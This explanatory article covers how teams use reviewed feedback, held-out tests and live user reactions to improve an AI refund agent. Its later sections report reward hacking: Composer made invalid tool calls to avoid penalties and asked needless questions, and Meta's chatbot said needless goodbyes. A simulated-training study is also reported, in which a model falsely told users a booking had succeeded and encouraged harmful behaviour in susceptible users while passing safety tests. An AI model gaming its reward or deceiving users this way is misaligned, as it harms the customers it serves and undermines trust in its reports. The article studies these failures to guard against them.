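A correction can pass the filter and still be false. A customer with 20-month-old headphones might say in good faith that "Faulty items have 24 months", which is also a general claim. If the team copied it into the reference set, a version of the agent that followed the real policy would fail the test.

Customers asking for refunds also have money at stake. In the earlier example, every thumbs-down was for a bad answer. Suppose instead that 500 of the 9,000 good answers are correct refusals, and 5% of the customers who receive them give a thumbs-down. That adds 25 votes, so a third of the 75 thumbs-down are for correct answers. A team that treated them all as failures would push the agent towards approving every refund.

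Before a case enters the reference set, a specialist should therefore review it like any other trace, using the policy that applied that day. The specialist needs to read the customer's message because it may contain a fact the agent missed, such as the charging fault. The vote adds no such fact and could sway the specialist, as an automated judge's verdict could, so the team had better hide it until the specialist has decided. The team also marks the case as coming from feedback so that nobody later counts it as part of a random sample.

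## Using reviewed feedback to change the agent

Once a specialist has confirmed that the headphones refusal was wrong, the team knows what the agent should have done but still has to work out what to change.

### Finding the part that failed

The trace usually narrows down the cause:

| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| No policy page covers faulty goods | Write the page |
| The page exists, but the search didn't return it | Fix the search |
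| The agent read the page and applied the wrong paragraph | Change the instructions or the page's wording |
| The agent chose the right rule but tried to pay $800 instead of $80 | Put a hard limit in the payment tool |
| The agent keeps making the same mistake despite the right page and clear instructions | Retrain the model or switch to another |

A missing page and a failed search look the same in the trace, so somebody has to check by hand whether the page exists. The team can quickly test some of the other diagnoses by adding the right paragraph to the agent's context and rerunning the request several times. If the agent now offers a refund, the search was probably at fault. If it still refuses, better search alone won't fix the problem.

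Measuring each step of an agent separately can keep a team from working on the wrong one. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at a financial platform. On 309 past questions, the agent's search included the right help article among 50 results 97% of the time, but its ranking model put that article first only 56% of the time. The language model that read the top results chose the right article for 81% of the questions. Replacing this language model with GPT-4o changed the result by less than a percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking.

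One failure can also have several causes. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which an agent had to request a payment. The agent left out a required email address, and the payment service returned an error. The agent's software hid the error, logged the step as a success and let the agent declare the task finished. An instruction to include the address would fix only this kind of request. The paper's repair makes the error visible and requires evidence that the payment request exists before the agent can finish, so it should catch other failed payments too.

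Reading a handful of traces may not reveal which cause matters most. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses some language models to propose explanations from a sample of traces and others to test each explanation against the whole collection. Experts who used its reports to modify an agent raised the agent's score by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts who used the best alternative system's reports.

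### Keeping test cases out of the fix

If an engineer rewrites the instructions until the agent gets the headphones case right, passing that case is weak evidence that the agent will handle other cases correctly. The engineer might have added "refund headphones that don't charge", which doesn't help the agent when the next customer reports a leaking kettle.

The team should therefore divide its reviewed failures before anyone starts on a fix. Suppose specialists have found 60 cases where the agent wrongly refused faulty goods. The engineer reads 40 of them and designs the change. The other 20 stay hidden until the change is ready, along with some correct refusals that the agent should still make. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for automated repairs to a system that runs machine-learning experiments, where the hidden cases include both decisions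 the repair should correct and decisions it should leave alone.

Near-duplicates need to stay on the same side of the split. If ten complaints concern one bad batch of headphones and five of them are among the hidden cases, an instruction that mentions headphones will look better than it is. Splitting by product or by date avoids most of this overlap.

Chen and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks. Their system diagnoses failures on the first set and proposes a patch. It accepts the patch only if the target fault becomes less common on the second set and the number of newly broken tasks there stays within a limit. The final score comes from the third set, which, like a judge's test set, played no part in the changes. Agents running on GPT-5 mini gained 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points on the final sets of four benchmarks. These sets were small, with 34 to 100 tasks each, but every score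 is an average of three runs.

### Labels from live support work at Airbnb

Airbnb tested whether support staff could label an AI system's work while serving customers. The system searches Airbnb's documents and drafts replies for the staff. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), "agent" means a human support worker.

Forty workers labelled more than 5,000 cases from customers in the United States. The cases came through a messaging channel where the company had hours to reply. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day and stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. The system showed the worker two drafts in random order. The worker chose the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the relevance of the documents it was based on, and added any missing information.

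Under Airbnb's earlier method, people labelled logged and simulated conversations offline, and each update of the models took three months. The live method cut this to weeks. To compare the quality of the labels, human reviewers and a language model checked whether they fitted the replies that customers received:

| Label | Agreement offline | Agreement live |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 63.5% | 83.2% |
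| Adoption | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% |

The old tools couldn't capture everything a draft was missing, so there is no offline figure for missing knowledge. Agreement here measures only consistency, so a worker who misunderstood the cancellation policy could give a customer the wrong answer, mark the matching document as relevant, and still get a perfect agreement score.

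Zhao and colleagues then trained the search, ranking and writing models on each kind of label and compared them with the existing system:

| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness, scored by models | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
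| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels gave the best result on every measure, but offline labels had already produced roughly 40% to 70% of each gain. In direct comparisons, people preferred the newly trained model's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. Workers' draft adoption rate rose by 4.5%.

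The extra gain from live labels may come from differences in the data rather than from labelling during live work. The offline labels covered different conversations, some of them simulated. The test cases came from the last part of the live data, which probably favoured models trained on earlier live cases.

A second experiment isolates the effect of timing. Workers used the same tool to label about 2,000 cases, either during the conversation or after it ended. The delay made almost no difference to the labels for preference, adoption and relevance, so timing can't explain much of the improvement in these labels over offline ones. The better tool, the different cases, or the workers' knowledge of conversations they had handled themselves seem more likely causes.

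For missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% with immediate labels and 63.9% with delayed ones. Most of this drop came from the language model that checked the labels. Its agreement score fell by 18.5 points, compared with 6.5 points for the human reviewers. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking about missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the other questions until later. Each question typically took a worker one to two minutes.

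The live labels also needed cleaning, so a language model removed 14.3% of the examples before training the search and ranking models, and 34.5% before training the writing model. Without this filter, the first measure in the table fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation overlap fell from 0.131 to 0.112, while the other measures barely changed. These unfiltered results match those from offline labels. Taken at face value, the results show that live labels were better than offline labels for finding and citing documents only after filtering.

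Training on the drafts that workers clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues limited the training data to those drafts that workers had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap was 0.137. Workers may check a draft's facts more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer than when they are only choosing between two drafts.

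Training on a mix of old and new labels, rather than new ones alone, raised the precision of the top eight documents by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. The benefit for writing replies may be smaller with stronger models. Helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion.

### Replaying corrected cases before an update

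Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can affect its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A team can often change the instructions, the documents or a separate set of rules instead. These changes are easier to inspect and undo.

At the financial platform that Wu and colleagues describe, people review failures and the team replays stored conversations before any update. When the agent hands a customer to a support worker, the worker sees the articles and rules available to the agent and marks what went wrong. If the right article ranked too low, the case becomes training data for the ranking model. If no article covers the question, somebody has to improve the search or write a new article.

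In one replay test, Wu and colleagues reran 200 past conversations, changing only the instructions for the agent's final decision. They kept the search results fixed so that differences in the search couldn't affect the comparison. Over three rounds, they checked which answers had improved or worsened, and people approved small changes to the wording of the instructions. The share of conversations with every turn correct rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and the other two added one conversation in total.

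The same 200 conversations had guided the changes, so the gain on new ones could be smaller. Wu and colleagues treat this result as a development check. For their main evaluation, they used another 200 conversations that they had kept out of all training. Retraining both the ranking model and the model that makes the final decision raised the share of fully correct conversations in this second set from 86.5% to 92.5%. The instructions were already in place, so this test doesn't measure how much they contributed.

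Retraining the ranking model alone added 2 percentage points, a net gain of four conversations. Even if four conversations improved and none became worse, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.125. Retraining the decision model alone added 4 points, which is more convincing if few conversations became worse, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many did.

### Rules that an expert approves

A team can also leave the agent unchanged and correct its output afterwards. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud, 2026) proposes this for work such as processing invoices.

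An expert opens a case and describes the error in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a rule. The rule has exact conditions, such as a certain supplier and reason for rejection, and an action, such as changing one field. Code then checks that the rule applies to the expert's case and looks for other matches in a sample of past cases. If the rule matches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows its conditions. After three failed attempts, the system warns the expert. A rule takes effect only after an expert approves it, and the system saves a copy of the old rules so the team can restore them.

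Omran and colleagues have released a working version for invoices, with software tests. They do not report an accuracy gain, so it remains unknown how much the rules improve an agent's decisions in practice.

The automatic narrowing could also make a rule too narrow. A rule about faulty goods should match other faulty goods, but a system that removes unexpected matches might restrict it to headphones. The expert should read the matched cases before deciding they are unwanted. The shop would also have to apply the refund agent's rules before the payment tool runs, since correcting the agent's final output can't recover money it has already sent.

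### Written comments that carry over to new questions

Experts can often explain what they want more easily than they can write an exact rule. Databricks' 2025 *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes an assistant that stores experts' written comments and retrieves the relevant ones when it answers later questions.

In its example, the assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, the database its users prefer. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant adds PostgreSQL to its document search and gives an answer that works there. The comment should not affect a question about drawing charts.

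Databricks tested the assistant on questions about Databricks documentation, none of which had been used in the feedback. With 32 comments, the score for meeting experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and the score for completeness rose by 12 percentage points. Automated judges gave both scores.

The comments came from the same set of expectations that the test measured, so the large gain shows that the assistant can apply known expectations to new questions. It is weaker evidence that 32 comments would cover what a real company's experts want. The competing products received no comments, so the test can't show whether they would have learned equally well from them.

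An agent may also fail to follow a comment it has stored. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on coding tasks with 29 checks based on real users' corrections. The models passed 31.6% of the checks without the corrections, 42.5% when they retrieved past corrections from a memory system, and 55.0% when they were given every rule. The figure reached 70.1% when each rule specified where it applied and a checker examined the agent's work. The refund team would therefore be safer enforcing a payment rule with a check in code than with a stored comment alone.

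### Corrections that spread too far or conflict

Suppose a specialist comments "Don't quote the 30-day limit" on the headphones reply, meaning that the limit is irrelevant to faulty goods. If the agent applies the comment to everyone, a customer thinking of returning a coat won't learn about the deadline until it has passed.

A memory of past corrections can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) uses 71 scenarios in which an agent typically receives corrections about one company and then handles a request about another. One scenario tests whether the agent applies a correction where it doesn't belong. The agent succeeded without memory, but it failed every time with three of the paper's own memory designs and scored 40% with a fourth.

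Their final design, which turns corrections into short rules with conditions, passed that scenario. It scored 95% across all scenarios, compared with 55% for a simple search of old conversations. The same team built the memory designs, the scenarios and the scoring guides, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

Retraining can also spread a correction too far. *RLVF* (2024) found that when existing methods taught a model to follow written feedback, the model also applied that feedback to unrelated requests. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by including corrections in different directions. Of the 117 examples they used to retrain the decision model, 53 taught it to ask a question instead of giving the wrong article, and 26 taught it to give an article instead of asking a needless question. The refund team could similarly pair each wrong refusal with a similar-looking correct one.

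Two reasonable corrections can also conflict. One specialist might tell the agent to ask for a photo of any fault before paying a refund, while another tells it to refund anything under $100 without questions. The agent can't follow both when a customer asks for a refund on faulty $80 headphones.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system first looks for a rule from the person making the request. If that person hasn't given one, it uses the rule that the most corrections support, and if there is no majority, it applies neither. This works for preferences, such as which measure of revenue an analyst likes. It works less well for refunds, because the majority may only reflect which specialist writes the most comments. Whoever is responsible for the refund policy should decide, as with conflicting labels.

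Other conflicts arise when a later correction replaces an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues' system compares new feedback with its existing rules and can revise or replace them, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. Databricks' *MemAlign*, which applies experts' comments to automated judges, lets people delete or overwrite outdated comments. When the shop changes its returns policy, specialists may not think to withdraw a comment from six months ago. The team can still find that comment if it records the policy version behind each correction, as it does for each entry in the reference set.

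### What replaying old cases can detect

Replay can reveal both kinds of problem if the team includes old cases that the correction should change, similar ones that it should leave alone, and the cases behind earlier corrections. If the agent stops telling customers with unwanted coats about the 30-day limit, it is applying the comment too broadly. If the case behind the photo rule starts failing when the team adds the rule for refunds under $100, the two rules conflict.

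When the team changes an instruction, the agent has to write new replies during the replay. *AgentX* points out that rechecking an old experiment plan can't show whether a new instruction would produce a better one. When the team changes a tool, it can reuse the model's recorded request and rerun only the later steps.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tests fixes for six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. The fix for that failure sets a fixed limit on refunds. Its test sends the recorded request to the payment tool and runs the tool's new code, because replaying the tool's old result would return the bad refund whether or not the limit existed. All six cases used simulated models, and in each one the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

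However, one recording tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would catch them. Any test built from the same recordings would have missed 110 of these changes. For example, if the only recorded case is a mistaken refund of $900, the test will still pass after somebody accidentally raises the limit from $100 to $500. The refund team would need cases just below and above $100, and cases where customers reported faults shortly before and after the twelve-month deadline.

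Old cases also can't reveal a conflict between rules if no past customer triggered it. When two rules could apply to the same refund, the team can write a request that tests both, such as one from a customer with a faulty $80 item and no photo.

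## Training directly on user reactions

In the methods described so far, a person judges a customer's reaction before it changes the agent. Some companies skip that step and train the model directly on the reactions. Training then treats a wrong answer as good if a customer gave it a thumbs-up.

### From a reaction to a new version

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used in its GPT-4o update. With user reactions as the reward, which is the score that training tries to raise, one cycle goes like this:

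1. The company logs each reply, the conversation before it and what the user did next.
2. It turns the reaction into a number, such as +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Since most replies get no reaction, it may train a reward model to predict how users would react to any reply.
3. It adjusts the main model's weights so that replies with a high reward become more likely.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests.
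5. It releases that version, collects reactions to it and starts again.

Suppose the shop trained its refund agent directly on customer votes. If 5% of customers vote down a correct refusal, as in the earlier example, and 1% vote up a refund they weren't entitled to, the average reward is −0.05 for the refusal and +0.01 for the wrong payment. Training would favour the wrong payment, even though every customer voted honestly. This is reward hacking, where an agent raises its score through behaviour that doesn't serve the score's purpose.

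### The "love" reaction at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot to receive more "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts would make users return.

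Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The team raised that share to 10% in a training set of a million examples, then trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get one. They checked this reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to win hearts, so the check couldn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate once it did.

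The team then trained three versions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave two of them an extra reward for predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
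| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

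The aggressive version often ended conversations needlessly. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The model could therefore get a higher predicted score by saying goodbye, whether or not the user had finished.

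Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the use of "bye" increased more than half as much in the moderate version as in the aggressive one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A refund agent with the same habit might say goodbye before finding out what was wrong with the headphones.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

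### Why reactions should come from the current version

Suppose the refund agent's replies are too short, and customers vote them down. Training on those votes makes the replies longer. If the team keeps using the same votes, training will keep lengthening the replies past a good length, because the old data contain few reactions to replies that are too long. Reactions to the current version would show the team when to stop.

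A test at Meta supports this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained two copies of one version, one with prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other with prompts from older models' conversations. In a live test, the copy trained with the newer prompts did 10.6% better on how much active users engaged with the characters and 1.6% better on how regularly people used them.

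Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on people's choices between pairs of replies in live test chats up to September 2024. It predicted 61% of the choices in the last batch from its training period, but only 50% to 51% in three later batches, no better than guessing.

The same problem can develop within a single training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), which doesn't involve user feedback, measured how often a reward model encouraged proposals that were actually worse than average. For a fixed reward model, this share rose from 18% at step 16 to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. For a reward model recalibrated during training, it stayed between 30% and 36%. The recalibrated model was less accurate than the fixed one at first, but its accuracy held up much better as the trained model changed.

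### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a programming tool with a coding agent called Composer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2's main reinforcement learning takes place in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. In March 2026, the company described an additional method that trains Composer on live use.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their system collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the weights, checks the result on the company's tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training.

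In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor made these measurements itself and published them without sample sizes or confidence intervals. Composer's reward also comes partly from its edits, so the rise in lasting edits is weaker evidence of better work than an independent check of the code would be.

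Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. The first relied on Cursor's system discarding any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose Composer had a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A valid attempt would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid tool call would earn nothing. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

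In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, even when the request was clear. A risky edit could earn a negative reward, but Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, though it hasn't published the new formula.

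Meta found the opposite bias. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so reward models trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. A team therefore can't assume that training on user reactions will teach a model to ask the right number of questions, because the effect depends on which reactions the team counts and when people give them.

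Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more places to exploit the reward. They also argue that a model gets away with less with real users than on a benchmark, so each exploit becomes "a bug report" that helps improve the system. This makes sense for problems that users or monitors can see, such as an agent that won't edit a programmer's file. But a customer who believes a wrong answer about a refund won't know to report it.

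### Learning from corrections

A thumbs-down doesn't show what a better reply would have been. Two newer methods use reactions that contain more information.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion tool at Tencent Cloud that was trained on the code developers finally kept. When the tool suggests text between two blocks of code, the system tracks that gap until the developer moves elsewhere, then treats whatever fills it as the right answer to the original request. A language model trims this answer to the part the developer needed at the time, and another check removes unsuitable examples.

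Developers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. The gain carried over to users outside the company, and performance kept improving as the team added data. But acceptance doesn't prove the code was correct, and suggestions trimmed for quick reading might be easier to accept even if they are no better.

Dong and colleagues rely on the developer being responsible for the finished code, but a customer isn't responsible for the shop's returns policy. In the refund example, the closest equivalent to the finished code is a draft that a support specialist has edited.

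Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the customer's next message instead, without a reward model. They give the model this message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply. The training signal for a token is:

signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

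Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the model gave one of the unwanted words a probability of 0.4, and the complaint lowers this to 0.1, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4. Training makes that word less likely when someone next asks for a yes or no. If the user's next message is on a different subject, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns little from it.

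The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved on every test, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where an automated judge compares replies. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on that test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding problems. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead produced smaller gains and slightly worse results on the hard problems.

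The original replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the users were not reacting to the models in training. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the method, and they have not tested the method in a live product. They also warn that the method alone does not separate helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. If a customer insists that a correct refusal is wrong, training on that reaction may make the model less likely to give the same refusal to other customers too.

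### Manipulation in simulated training

Before these deployments became public, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how badly such training could go. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios.

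In one scenario, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded. It sometimes tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In another scenario, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with the model. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed no difference from the original model.

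No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful replies could earn good ratings. The study therefore shows that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The booking scenario is close to ordinary agent work. For example, if an agent reports that it has paid a refund, the customer may well give it a thumbs-up before checking the bank account.

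### What direct training offers

The best argument for direct training is that the model learns from real people doing real work. Simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones, and experts may not know what a programmer or shopper wanted. When an edit survives in a codebase, it gives the team information they would otherwise have to pay an expert for.

Training on user reactions can also use far more data than experts could read, but most companies don't have that much. Meta's training set contained 100,000 hearts. With 1,000 conversations a day and the voting rates in the earlier example, the refund agent would receive about 14 votes a day and take nearly 20 years to collect 100,000. Counting signals other than votes would shorten this.

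Fast retraining helps only when user reactions arrive quickly and reflect the quality of the work. Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour. If an agent's wrong refund were discovered only in the monthly accounts, a five-hour training cycle could have produced about 140 newer versions by then. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also more informative because users will be judging finished work.

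### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Giving user reactions a small weight limits the damage, as the "love" experiment showed, but doesn't remove it. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. That would probably discourage needless goodbyes, but they haven't tested it.

Nie and colleagues went further and kept predicted user reactions out of the reinforcement learning reward. Annotators' preferences provided the main reward, while the predicted reactions only helped rank candidate replies for an earlier stage of training. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after launch improved engagement in live tests. This suggests a company can use reactions without training directly on them, although engagement doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

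The failure of V12 led to another safeguard. A reward model based on user conversations scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, based on internal test conversations, scored V12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. V12 reduced real users' engagement by 2.9%.

The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep such scores below 65%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and did better. Three versions are too few to show that 65% is the right limit, and other things changed too, but comparing two reward models based on different data takes little effort.

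Filtering the training data is less reliable. Williams and colleagues used a stronger language model to remove conversations with harmful replies. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy scenario, adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the team could have mistaken this approach for a success.

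Hiding an unwanted feature from the reward model may not keep it out of replies either. Meta removed all emojis from the text its reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model being trained had copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team also had to clean up the training prompts.

There is better evidence for monitoring, since counting edits exposed one of Composer's exploits and counting goodbyes exposed the habit at Meta. But it works only for behaviour that somebody thought to count. For the refund agent, it would be useful to count things including refusals, payments, questions and conversations that end without a decision.

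The release tests should also compare each new version with an older, well-tested one, not just with the version before it. If each version were 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the last, any single comparison between consecutive versions would be unlikely to detect the loss, but accuracy would fall by 10 points over 100 versions, which could take three weeks at Cursor's pace.

Expert review can then be separate from the fast cycle. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to correct a reward model at regular intervals. A stronger model grades fresh replies from the latest version, and the researchers retrain the reward model on those grades before continuing. The refund team could have specialists grade some of these replies, so that a mistake customers like doesn't keep earning a high reward.

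Experts also need to read a random sample of live conversations. If the agent misled only the 2% of customers most likely to believe it, its overall accuracy would fall by just 2 points. But a random sample of 200 conversations would include four of these cases on average, and there is a 98% chance it would include at least one.

It seems safest not to let user reactions influence a refund agent's decisions about money. Code and expert labels can determine whether a customer is owed a refund. The agent could then write several replies that all give the correct decision, and a model of customer reactions could choose among them. This would let customers influence the tone without rewarding the agent for paying invalid claims.
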